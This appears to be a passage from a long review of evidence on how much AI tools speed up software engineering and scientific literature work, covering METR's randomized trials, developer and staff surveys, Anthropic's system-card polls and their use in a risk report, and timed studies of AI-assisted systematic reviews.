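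Borg and colleagues did find differences in style. People extending AI-assisted code more often made an already complicated function worse (55% of solutions against 31%), while those extending handwritten code more often passed long lists of simple values between functions, which is also considered a fault. Four of the AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, and nobody without AI added more than 660. The trial had a good chance of detecting only large effects, so it is decent evidence that AI assistance doesn't make code much harder to maintain, but it could have missed a moderate effect.

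One feature in a small application also can't show what happens to a project over months. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, summarises research which found that projects that adopted the code editor Cursor produced code faster for the first two months, and that warnings from automatic code checks and the complexity of the code increased over time. That research was not a randomized trial, so the projects may have differed in other ways, but it is a reason to doubt that a speedup in the first weeks lasts.

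### Does AI help people who are learning?

METR expected AI to help experts more when they work with unfamiliar tools. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 developers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which could see their code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

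The AI group needed about 23 minutes and the others about 25, according to The Decoder's reading of the results. That is a speedup of roughly 1.09x, which could easily be chance. The quiz scores differed much more. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors.

The speedup was small even though the assistant could write the full, correct code for both tasks on request. Many participants didn't simply ask for it. Some sent up to 15 questions, and some spent more than 30% of the available time writing them. Shen and Tamkin watched all the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked. People who handed the coding over completely were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% on the quiz. Those who had the AI write the code and then asked questions until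 they understood it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Those who kept asking the AI to find and fix errors took 31 minutes and scored 24%.

These groups are tiny, with 26 people split across six patterns, and the participants chose their own way of working. The randomized comparison is stronger evidence. It suggests that a developer working with AI may save little time on an unfamiliar library and also end up less able to spot mistakes in code that uses it. That matters for anyone responsible for code an AI wrote, although a quiz taken right after the task can't show whether the gap lasts.

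### METR's second trial

The developers in the Google trial and in Borg's and Shen's experiments worked mostly with code completion or chat. By late 2025 many programmers had moved to AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR began a second trial in August 2025 to measure the effect of the newer tools (METR, 2026).

The later trial kept the main features of the first but was larger, with 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. Pay fell from $150 an hour to $50.

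The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, a speedup of 1.22x, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more (1.61x to 0.92x). The new developers took 4% less time, a speedup of 1.04x, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more (1.18x to 0.92x). Both intervals include a small slowdown.

The result for returning developers is still a large change from the first trial's 0.84x, but only 10 of the original 16 came back, and they had had months to practise. It is harder to explain why new developers seem to have gained less, since their smaller and younger projects should have suited AI better. The difference could be chance, because the two intervals overlap almost completely. METR thinks both estimates are probably too low.

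### How selection can hide a speedup

METR's main reason is that developers who expected the most from AI did not take part. The trial required developers to do about half of their tasks without it, and more of them than before refused to do so. One of the original participants told METR that they were torn, because they wanted to help but liked working with AI a lot. If the people who refuse are those whom AI speeds up most, the average speedup among the remaining developers is lower than among all developers.

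Between 30% and 50% of the developers also told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI saves the most time on those tasks, even an otherwise perfect trial will measure a smaller speedup than the developers get in their ordinary work.

Lower pay probably made both problems worse. Developers may be willing to do a task the slow way for $150 an hour but not for $50. So the rise in refusals doesn't come entirely from better AI, though METR believes higher expectations were the main cause.

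During the trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If developers mostly abandoned long, tedious tasks, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it is, and the trial would understate the advantage of AI.

Time tracking was also a problem, because the measured speedup depends on whether developers log the time an agent works alone. Developers who ran several agents at once could not easily say how long each task took, and METR treats their figures as unreliable.

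The argument about selection relies on developers' expectations that AI would help with the missing tasks, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be badly wrong. Developers may refuse to give up AI because working without it is tedious, even if they would be no slower. But the forecasts in the first trial did contain some information, since AI did not slow developers down on the tasks for which they had predicted the largest savings. The missing tasks would therefore probably have raised the estimate, but nobody can tell from this trial by how much.

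METR is cautious about the size of the effect but fairly confident about its direction. It writes in its *Progress Report* (2026) that recent models cause "material acceleration", and that this kind of trial no longer measures it reliably. The alternatives METR lists all have drawbacks. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive trials would reduce the number of refusals. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout would stop them from holding back individual tasks, but more of them would refuse to take part. Giving everyone the same tasks would also prevent this holding back, but would bring back the artificial conditions of the web-server experiment.

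### How much do tasks and developers differ?

An outside analyst used METR's released trial data to check how much selection could plausibly matter. The analyst first ran a regression like METR's on all developers together and found that they took 6% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.06x.

The analyst then split the tasks by how much time developers had predicted, before the coin flip, that AI would save. AI cut the time by 12% (1.14x) on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% (1.05x) on the others. The forecasts were again right about which group of tasks AI would speed up more, but the difference is small. The true difference may be smaller, because the analyst tried several thresholds and chose one hour partly for its larger difference. A separate model estimated a speedup for each developer, and the highest was 1.33x (25% less time).

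The analyst then supposed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing, and that they resembled the ones in the data that had gained most. This raised the overall estimate to about 20% less time, or 1.25x, which suggests that moderate selection could make a respectable speedup barely visible. The estimate isn't an upper limit, because it assumes that the missing tasks gained no more than the best of those that developers submitted. One developer kept 20-hour tasks out of the trial because AI could finish them in 2 hours, which would be a 10x speedup, far larger than any in the reanalysis.

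### What METR's own transcripts show

If the people who gain most from AI won't work without it, researchers can instead study what they do with it. Amy Deng of METR collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026. After another AI model condensed the longer transcripts, GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful part of the work by hand. Deng instructed it to count no time for failed attempts, setting up agents or fixing trivial mistakes that the agent itself had made. Dividing these estimates by the time each staff member had spent at the keyboard gave speedup factors of about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person.

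METR checked 34 of the AI model's estimates against estimates by staff, and the two differed by a factor of two to three on average. The model's estimates are accurate enough to tell 1x from 10x, but not 3x from 5x.

Deng calls the results a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because the AI model's time estimates were too long. In most of the 34 comparisons, its estimate was longer than the human's. It tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it assessed each session separately, so it could miss that a later session had undone the work. Its estimates also assumed an average experienced engineer, but METR's staff mostly do work they specialise in, which they would finish sooner. When Deng asked several colleagues how much faster Claude Code had made them that day, every answer was below the estimate from the transcripts.

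The other large reason is that people did work they would not have done by hand. Such work made up about 47% of the estimated hours in a sample of eight pull requests from one staff member. If that person's measured speedup was 4x and the extra work was worth nothing, only 53% of the estimated hours would count, and the speedup would drop to 2.1x. The extra work was probably worth something, so the true value lies between 2.1x and 4x. The measured speedup also leaves out the parts of the day when the person didn't use Claude Code. Epoch AI, a research institute, made a similar estimate for engineers who build OpenAI's Codex and also calls it an upper bound, because the engineers would have built less, or something different, without AI.

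The transcripts also show that the staff member with the highest factor kept an average of at least 2.3 main agents running at the same time, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. This is only a correlation, and the extra agents may have been doing less valuable work. But both METR trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may have missed most of any benefit from working on several at once. Deng suspects that this design understates how much AI can help people who organise their work around it.

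### The results side by side

The speedup factors below do not all measure the same thing. Cui and colleagues counted output per week, the transcript study covers only work that people chose to do with AI, and the other studies timed tasks.

| Study | Participants and work | Speedup factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers, one web server, 2022 | 2.26x | 1.27x to 9.1x |
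| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers, weekly pull requests, from 2022 | 1.26x | 1.06x to 1.46x |
| ANZ Bank experiment | about 100 participants, Python exercises | 1.42x or 1.73x | – |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers, one set task, 2024 | 1.27x | 0.97x to 1.67x |
| Borg and colleagues, first phase | 76 solutions, not randomized, 2024 | 1.44x | – |
| Borg and colleagues, second phase | 75 developers extending earlier code without AI | 1.27x | includes 1x |
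| METR, first trial | 16 developers, own projects, early 2025 | 0.84x | 0.72x to 0.98x |
| METR, second trial | 10 returning developers, own projects, from August 2025 | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| METR, second trial | 47 new developers, own projects, from August 2025 | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |
| Outside reanalysis of the second trial | all developers together | 1.06x | – |
| Outside reanalysis, adjusted | assumes that half of the tasks and developers are missing | 1.25x | – |
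| Shen and Tamkin | 52 developers learning a new library | about 1.09x | includes 1x |
| METR, transcripts | 7 staff using Claude Code, January 2026 | 1.5x to 13x, as an upper bound | – |

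## What speedups do engineers and researchers report, and can the reports be trusted?

Asking people how much AI helps them costs far less than running a trial, and it reaches people who would refuse to join one. Their estimates are also higher than most trial results. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, engineers and researchers typically put their gain between 1.4x and 4x, depending on the question and who answered it.

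### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It found them on GitHub, in university and conference directories, on X, and through its staff's own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Around 70% of participants received payment, $200 on average. On average, participants had been programming for 12 years, using AI to program for 19 months, and using coding agents for seven months.

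One question asked about speed, meaning how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. Three others asked about value, which the survey defined as whatever the respondents, their team or their leadership would find valuable:

- how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them
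- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

The median answers on value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, and the median answer on speed was 3x. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up, but was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years, and the median was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026, and 2.5x as a forecast for March 2027.

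The answers to METR's questions were not as consistent as it had intended. A person who would have needed two months without AI should also say that they would have produced half the value, but the two answers differed noticeably. METR also expected the number of copies to exceed the number of months, since several people sharing one job lose time coordinating, but it found no clear sign of this. Differences in wording seem to have changed the answers by amounts that differences in meaning don't explain, so part of the gap between 1.4x and 2x may come from the wording alone.

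### Checks on the answers

METR gave each response penalty points for contradictions, such as working time that added up to far more than 100%, or a speed answer that implied a slowdown alongside a value answer that implied a gain. It removed the 10 of 359 respondents with the most points. About two thirds of respondents were flagged at least once, but most of the main results hardly depend on the cutoff for removal. The exception is the 3x median for speed, which can shift with the cutoff.

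METR also examined the claims of the seven people who reported a gain of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and is confident that both overstated the change. Two others described feats that didn't match METR's sense of what AI agents can do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount, but METR thinks the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. METR couldn't confirm a 10x gain in value for any of the seven. This is a reason to discount the highest answers, but it doesn't show that the typical answer is wrong.

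METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected for overestimation, since they know better than most that developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. METR leans weakly towards this explanation, but its staff may also have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. People who used AI more, had more experience with it, or worked at startups reported larger gains. Practice may increase the gains, or people who believe in AI may use it more.

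METR also asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary. If workers' salaries equalled the value of their work, and they personally bore the loss of output from going without the tools, this would match a value uplift of 1 ÷ 0.71, or 1.41x. METR considers the evidence weak. It surveyed workers, though employers get most of the benefit, and it had an AI model guess each person's salary from their employer and location. Some people offered more than their whole estimated wage.

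### Anthropic's survey of 132 employees

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025. They reported an average productivity gain of 50% (1.5x) and recalled a gain of 20% (1.2x) a year earlier. Claude was involved in 59% of their work, up from 28%.

Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, offered answers in bands, such as getting "40-60% more done in the same time". These answers cover the amount of work done, but not whether the extra work was worth doing. The highest band was anything above 100%, so the average depends on the number used for it. Fourteen percent of respondents chose that band, and counting them as 200% instead of 100% would raise the average by 14 percentage points.

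The respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work wouldn't have been done otherwise. If a person gets 1.5 times as much done and uses Claude for 59% of it, this extra work equals about 0.24 times what they would have done without Claude. The gain is therefore worth roughly 1.26x if the extra work has no value and 1.5x if it is as valuable as the rest. The extra work probably has some value, since it includes tests, documentation and small repairs to code that people had long put up with. The calculation is crude because it combines averages from different questions and treats shares of work as shares of output.

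Some respondents said tasks took them much longer with Claude, usually because they had to debug or clean up its code. Anthropic suggests that the people who saved time were picking tasks whose results they could check quickly. More than half of respondents said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work, so the reported gains come largely from work they supervised.

The survey first asked for respondents' names, which may have discouraged criticism of their employer's product. Of the 132 answers, 68 came from posts in internal chat channels and 64 from direct messages to 207 people, a response rate of 31%. Anthropic warns about both problems and about relying on people's memory of the previous year. It also notes that merged pull requests per engineer rose 67% after its engineering teams adopted Claude Code, which roughly fits the survey, though that count includes the extra work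 too.

### Polls in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic also polls small groups of its technical staff when it releases a model, and publishes the results in the system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks.

In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Opus 4.5, most of them among its 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. Each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks and then estimated how much more productive it made them. The median estimate was 100% more productive (2x) and the mean was 220% (3.2x). Anthropic had decided that it could rule out dangerous research ability if the median was below 3x and fewer than half of the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher. The results met both conditions, though the mean was above 3x.

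Anthropic chose a broader group of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, including people in infrastructure and maintenance. Their estimated speedups ranged from 30% to 700% (1.3x to 8x), with a median of 2x and a mean of 2.5x. Because the group was so small, leaving out the one person who answered 700% would lower the mean to about 2.2x.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger figure for Claude Mythos Preview. Staff estimated their productivity compared with having no AI at all, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4x. The geometric mean of three answers is the cube root of their product, so 1x, 4x and 16x give 4x, while their ordinary average is 7x. A few huge answers raise the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

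| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 staff | how much more they got done | mean 1.5x |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | productivity gain | median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | 16 staff from varied roles | productivity gain | median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 130 staff | productivity compared with no AI | geometric mean about 4x |
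| METR, February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | value of their work | medians 1.4x to 2x |
| METR, same survey | same people | speed on their tasks | median 3x |

The apparent jump from 2x to 4x between February and April partly reflects a change of method, since the two polls had different respondents and different kinds of average. Anthropic also didn't publish the question behind the 4x figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from a nonprofit that works on AI safety, sets out several things it could mean:

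- Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.
- Anthropic would do equally well without AI if it had four times as many similar staff.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

Quadrupling the staff helps much less than making everyone four times as fast. Last week's work also includes tasks that people took on only because AI made them quick. The essay estimates the staff's overall speedup at about 1.55x, with low confidence, and predicts that Anthropic employees who have thought about the question in detail would answer closer to 1.5x than 4x.

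In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, Anthropic employees claimed several times that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a method that a human had specified. Anthropic checked only the positive claims, so it would have missed contributions that people underrated.

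### How a staff poll became a safety argument

Besides asking about productivity in its Opus 4.6 poll, Anthropic also asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. It used the answers in its February 2026 risk report as its main evidence that the model couldn't automate research and so posed very little risk of that kind.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) criticised this use. The most reassuring answer staff could give was that replacement was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Staff who put the chance at 1% and staff who put it at 45% had to give the same answer, so the risk could still be substantial even if everyone chose it.

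The survey's wording may also have lowered the answers. Its title named the safety threshold, its opening stated that the results would help decide whether the model had reached it, and the key table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considers these smaller problems than the missing answer options.

At first, three of the 16 people thought replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five, partly because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent, and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It did not question the other 11 in the same way. If some of them had also misread the question, correcting only the five would bias the total against the model. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic applied strong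 pressure. But one of the five never directly answered the question again, and Anthropic still counted that person as a no. METR considered this a significant error and expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR also found 16 responses too few and, given its experience with developers' estimates, doubts that people can judge these things accurately. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and an option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage. It still agrees that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because its own tests and months of public use supported that conclusion. The 2x median came from the same 16 people, so the framing may also have lowered their productivity estimates, though METR's complaint was about the replacement question.

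### Why the reports may run high

People may mistake saved effort for saved time. In Anthropic's survey, respondents said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves. If AI replaces an hour of tedious coding with an hour of easy checking, the work may feel faster even though it takes just as long. This explanation is a guess, but some developers in METR's 2025 trial did find working with AI less tiring.

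Respondents may also be estimating uplift on new tasks, which includes work they would never have done by hand. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff did this. METR asked its own respondents about value to prevent this, but it can't tell how many really thought about value, and many complained that the survey was tiring.

The people who answer may also be unusual. METR's survey had a 2% response rate, so its sample could easily contain too many people with strong views on AI. Anthropic's respondents use Claude every day and work for the company that sells it. The mean estimate fell from 3.2x among heavy users to 2.5x in a broader group, even though the broader group had a newer model. The median did not change, which suggests that selecting heavy users mostly added a few very high answers, but the samples are too small to be sure.

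The median speedup that METR's survey respondents recalled for March 2025, 1.3x, almost exactly matches the 1.32x that developers in its trial forecast at about that time. METR takes this as a sign that the survey is consistent with earlier beliefs. But the trial measured 0.84x, a slowdown, so matching the forecast doesn't show that the recalled figure is accurate. As far as METR knows, the trial is the only study that has both surveyed and measured the same people on the same quantity.

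Those developers overestimated their speed by about half. If people in 2026 overestimated by as much, the speedups of 1.4x to 2x reported in METR's survey would really be about 0.9x to 1.3x. This correction may be too large, because people with more experience of AI may judge their speed better, but the trial gives no direct evidence that they do.

### Why they still deserve weight

The trials have the opposite problem. Developers with the most to gain from AI probably stayed out of METR's second trial, and others probably held back the tasks where AI would help most, because taking part could mean working without it. Surveys have no such requirement, so the keenest users can answer them.

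METR points out that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most surveys date from 2025 or later, when AI could do much more by itself. Some of the gap between survey and experimental results is therefore probably due to real progress in AI.

When METR asked about value in several ways, respondents were moderately consistent, and only 3% gave answers contradictory enough to remove. This is evidence that they held fairly stable opinions rather than choosing numbers at random. It doesn't show that the opinions are accurate, and some respondents may have noticed the repetition and made their answers match.

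If people always overestimate their speedup by the same factor, the bias matters less for measuring change, because it cancels when we compare two years. The median speedup in METR's survey rose from 1.3x in March 2025 to 2x in March 2026, a factor of about 1.5. Between METR's two trials, the estimate for returning developers rose from 0.84x to 1.22x, also a factor of about 1.5. The match may be luck, since both trial estimates are imprecise and only 10 developers returned. The survey also asked people to recall the earlier year, so anyone who believes AI is improving quickly could have remembered too small a speedup for 2025.

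### What to ask, and whom

METR's question about months is probably the most usable of the questions so far. It asks how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, so people can't score high just by building things they didn't need. The answer is in terms of time, like a speedup factor, and the question avoids the problem with asking about copies, where a high answer might only mean that large teams are inefficient. People still have to imagine how the work would have gone without AI. A company could make this easier by asking about one named project it recently finished.

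METR recommends putting questions about value to managers, or to people who study productivity professionally, rather than to engineers. A manager sees what the team delivered and doesn't experience the relief of skipping a tedious task. Managers also already decide whether AI tools are worth their price. But METR only expects managers to judge better and hasn't shown that they do, and a manager who has paid for the tools has a reason to defend the purchase.

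Redwood Research would instead survey employees who understand exactly how the kinds of uplift differ, even if they aren't a representative sample. This makes sense because most people misread the question, but the employees who understand it are often already committed to a view on how fast AI is progressing. Asking both groups the same question about the same project would show whether they disagree, and checking their answers against the project's records would help show who was closer. METR also wants to survey its respondents again, to compare their forecast of 2.5x for March 2027 with the gain they report then.

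## How much time do AI tools for the scientific literature save?

Most of the trials and surveys so far concern programming. Researchers also spend many hours finding, reading and comparing papers, and AI tools now do parts of this work. Many studies test how accurate these tools are, but few have timed the same work with and without AI and included the time people spent checking the output. Those few mostly found that AI saves time, but far less than the software's speed suggests.

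### From a question to a cited answer

OpenScholar is a useful example because its developers published every step of how it works (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024). *Nature* published a later version of the paper in February 2026.

The developers split 45 million open-access papers into passages of 250 words. A model then turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. If a biologist asks how to image living cells without damaging them, the system turns the question into numbers too and retrieves the 100 passages whose numbers are closest. These may be relevant even if they share few words with the question. The system also generates keywords to search Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and searches academic sites on the web.

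A passage with similar numbers isn't always useful, so a second model reads the question together with each candidate and scores its relevance. The system keeps at most three passages per paper and gives some weight to how often other papers cite it. For questions that need several papers, a language model drafts an answer with citations from the ten best passages. It then writes up to three criticisms of the draft, for instance that it covers only one kind of experiment. It searches again if something is missing, and revises. Finally, it checks whether the passages support the claims that need a source, and adds missing citations.

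*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024) describes PaperQA2, a similar system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rank passages, summarise them and write the answer. When Asai and colleagues ran it, each question cost $0.30 to $2.30, compared with about $0.05 for OpenScholar with GPT-4o. Tools for systematic reviews add an extraction step, in which the AI fills in a table with each study's sample size, treatment and results.

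### How accurate are the answers?

Asai and colleagues had PhD students and postdoctoral researchers write 108 answers to questions in their own fields, using search engines but no AI. Each answer took 56 minutes on average. Sixteen scientists then compared these answers with AI answers. They preferred the answers from OpenScholar, an AI system that searches the literature, 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o and 51% of the time when it ran on its developers' own small model. They preferred GPT-4o's answers without the search system only 31% of the time.

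Length may explain part of this preference. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, OpenScholar's answers averaged 1,447 or 706 words, depending on the version, while the experts' averaged 424. Asai and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to breadth and depth, but the experts might have covered more too if they had written longer answers.

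OpenScholar did less well when its answers were graded against a list of points that a good answer should contain. On 100 computer-science questions, it scored 57.7 out of 100 with GPT-4o and 51.1 with the small model. GPT-4o alone scored 45.0 and PaperQA2 scored 45.6, although PaperQA2 couldn't use papers behind a paywall in this test.

The best-known problem is invented citations. In the same tests, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, made up 78% to 90% of its citations when it answered without a search system. Tools that have to cite passages they have retrieved largely avoid this problem, but a real paper may still not support the sentence that cites it. Asai and colleagues measured this with a score that falls when a claim lacks support or a citation is unnecessary. On questions that needed several papers, the versions of OpenScholar scored between 38 and 63 out of 100. Asai and colleagues consider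 its citations as accurate as the experts', so these scores partly reflect how strict the test is. A researcher who plans to rely on a claim still has to check it against the paper.

Systematic reviews, which follow a fixed protocol to try to find and combine all the research on a narrow question, allow more exact tests of AI tools. Reviewers screen the search results for relevant studies, extract data from each one, and rate how likely flaws in its design or reporting are to have distorted the result (its risk of bias). *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint, compared the system otto-SR with graduate-level researchers. In screening, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant articles, compared with 81.7% for the researchers, and both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones. Its extracted data were 93.1% accurate, compared with 79.7% for the researchers.

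Other tests of data extraction gave less consistent results. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports on a two-year evaluation in which AI-extracted data were 98% to 100% accurate, but 2% to 15% of the data were missing. Elicit, which sells a review tool, reports that the tool invented 1.0% of data points in a randomized trial, about the same share as experienced reviewers did. In *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model*, Bianchi (2025) tested Elicit independently on 20 trials. Elicit's data contradicted the human-extracted data in only 4.3% of cases but just partly matched it in 45.7%, and the tool did poorly on treatment effects, the numbers a review needs most. Mishra, Vats and Wang surveyed seven recent studies in *Human versus Artificial Intelligence for Data Extraction in Systematic Literature Reviews* and found accuracy as low as 37% for some regulatory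 and clinical-trial data.

Models disagree with people most when rating the risk of bias. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* collects three comparisons of ChatGPT models with human ratings, in which agreement ran from 0.16 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The figure for otto-SR was 0.98 on the same kind of trial, but its developers used a different statistic, which tends to be higher when most studies get the same rating. Human judgments also vary. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, three experienced reviewers' judgments differed significantly from those in the published reviews of the same trials.

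### Machine time and human time

The largest claimed speedups come from comparing the seconds a model takes with the minutes a person takes. In *Can AI assess literature like experts?*, ChatGPT took 19 seconds to rate a study's risk of bias, against an average of 16 minutes for experienced reviewers in earlier research. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude extracted the data from a trial in 89 seconds, against a typical 15 to 20 minutes by hand. Neither comparison includes the time a person would need to check the result, and the human times come from other studies, which used different papers.

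Studies that timed people checking and correcting the output found much smaller gains. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which five experienced reviewers in Japan filled in forms about papers on mpox. For some papers, they had a summary written by OpenAI's model o3. Forms took 27.5 minutes on average with the summary and 34.5 without it, a speedup of 1.25x. The result is uncertain because there were only 20 forms. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and papers, the researchers estimated a saving of 7.9 minutes, with an interval from 17.3 minutes saved to 1.5 minutes lost.

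In this trial, the reviewers still had to assess each paper and propose a clinical response themselves. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, probably about half of the average text. A newer system that read everything and drafted the whole form might save more time. However, the papers were in English and the summaries were in Japanese, the reviewers' native language, so some of the gain may have come from translation.

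*Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* describes a test of software that predates today's language models. Reviewers needed a median of 16.4 minutes to extract a trial's data by hand and 13.8 minutes to check and correct the data the software extracted, a speedup of 1.19x.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of AI data extraction checked by people. It took place within six systematic reviews that were already under way, so the conditions were realistic. Claude extracted the data first and a person verified it, while others extracted the same data without AI. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study. We can't convert that saving into a speedup factor without the total time per study, and the researchers found it hard to track time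 consistently.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Speedup factor | Human checking counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating risk of bias, per study | 16.2 minutes | 19 seconds | about 50x | no |
| Extracting trial data with Claude | 15 to 20 minutes | 89 seconds | 10x to 14x | no |
| Extracting mpox data with o3 summaries | 34.5 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 1.25x | yes |
| Extracting trial data with older software | 16.4 minutes | 13.8 minutes | 1.19x | yes |

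There is more evidence on screening. *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?* covers 56 studies of time savings, 45 on screening titles and abstracts and only two on extraction. In *How much can we save by applying artificial intelligence in evidence synthesis?*, a review of 25 studies, the time saved on abstracts ranged from 36% (1.56x) to more than 99% (over 100x). Such large savings are possible because people don't have to look at most of the abstracts that the software rejects. Saving time on full texts is harder. In the two-year evaluation, the researchers set the AI to keep anything possibly relevant, and it rejected only 6% to 22% of the papers that didn't belong, so people would still have had to read the rest.

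### One review, done twice

Time saved at one stage can create extra work at another, so it helps to time a whole review. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that did this for the British government in early 2024. Two junior researchers with similar experience separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK, and logged their hours. One worked without AI. The other used Elicit and Consensus to find papers, Claude 2 to help select and summarise them, and Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4 to help write the summary.

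| Stage | Share of hours without AI | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning for papers | 20% | 23 | 16 | 1.44x |
| Selecting papers | 8% | 10 | 14 | 0.71x |
| Analysing papers | 29% | 34 | 15 | 2.27x |
| Synthesis | 28% | 32.5 | 18.5 | 1.76x |
| Revisions | 15% | 18.25 | 27 | 0.68x |
| Whole review | 100% | 117.75 | 90.5 | 1.30x |

Work up to the first draft took 99.5 hours without AI and 63.5 with it, a speedup of 1.57x. But the government departments that had commissioned the reviews found the AI-assisted draft weaker, and it took almost nine hours longer to revise than the other draft. This reduced the overall speedup to 1.30x, or 1.36x excluding the four hours spent choosing AI tools.

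There was only one researcher on each side, so the difference could come from the people, and the hours exclude the time of the senior colleagues who reviewed the drafts. The tools are also nearly three years old, and better models would probably produce drafts that need less revision. The pattern is still informative, because the researcher with AI saved time on summarising and writing but lost time at the two stages that relied on having read the papers closely.

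### A full systematic review

Clark, McFarlane and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Systematic Review Automation Tools on Methodological Quality*, logged all 16 tasks in a systematic review of dietary supplements for kidney disease, which took two novice researchers about 126 hours. Screening took 7% of the hours, data extraction 8% and rating the risk of bias 19%. Other tasks included designing the search (13 hours), statistical analysis (16 hours) and writing (21 hours).

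Another team repeated six of the tasks with automation tools that predate language models, and took 11 hours 48 minutes instead of 41 hours 33 minutes. If the other tasks had taken the same time as before, the speedup for the whole review would have been 1.31x. But the software rated only four of the seven kinds of bias. If people had rated the other three by hand at the novices' pace, the speedup would have been about 1.18x. Even 1.18x may be too high, because the second team also had more experience.

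Even if AI did all the screening, extraction and bias rating instantly and without errors, this review would still have taken almost 84 hours, a speedup of only 1.5x. This limit is an example of Amdahl's law, and it is higher for larger reviews. Clark's team screened 586 records, but *Evaluating the relationship between citation set size, team size and screening methods* reports a median of 3,585 across 259 reviews. If the time to screen titles and abstracts grew in proportion, that step would have taken about 32 hours instead of 5, and the limit would rise to about 1.8x. *A transdisciplinary team approach to scoping reviews* describes a very large review whose team estimated that automated screening would have saved 800 hours, or 30% of the total, a speedup of 1.43x.

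The most striking claim comes from the developers of otto-SR, a system that automates screening and extraction. In a 2026 conference abstract, Cao reports that it reproduced and updated 12 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews, in two days. Cao estimates that this would have taken about 12 work-years by traditional methods. The system had 146,276 records to screen, so the savings must have been very large. But the time for traditional methods was estimated, not measured. People had also already framed the questions and designed the original reviews. Two people checked the system's output before it went into the final analyses, and the abstract doesn't give their hours.

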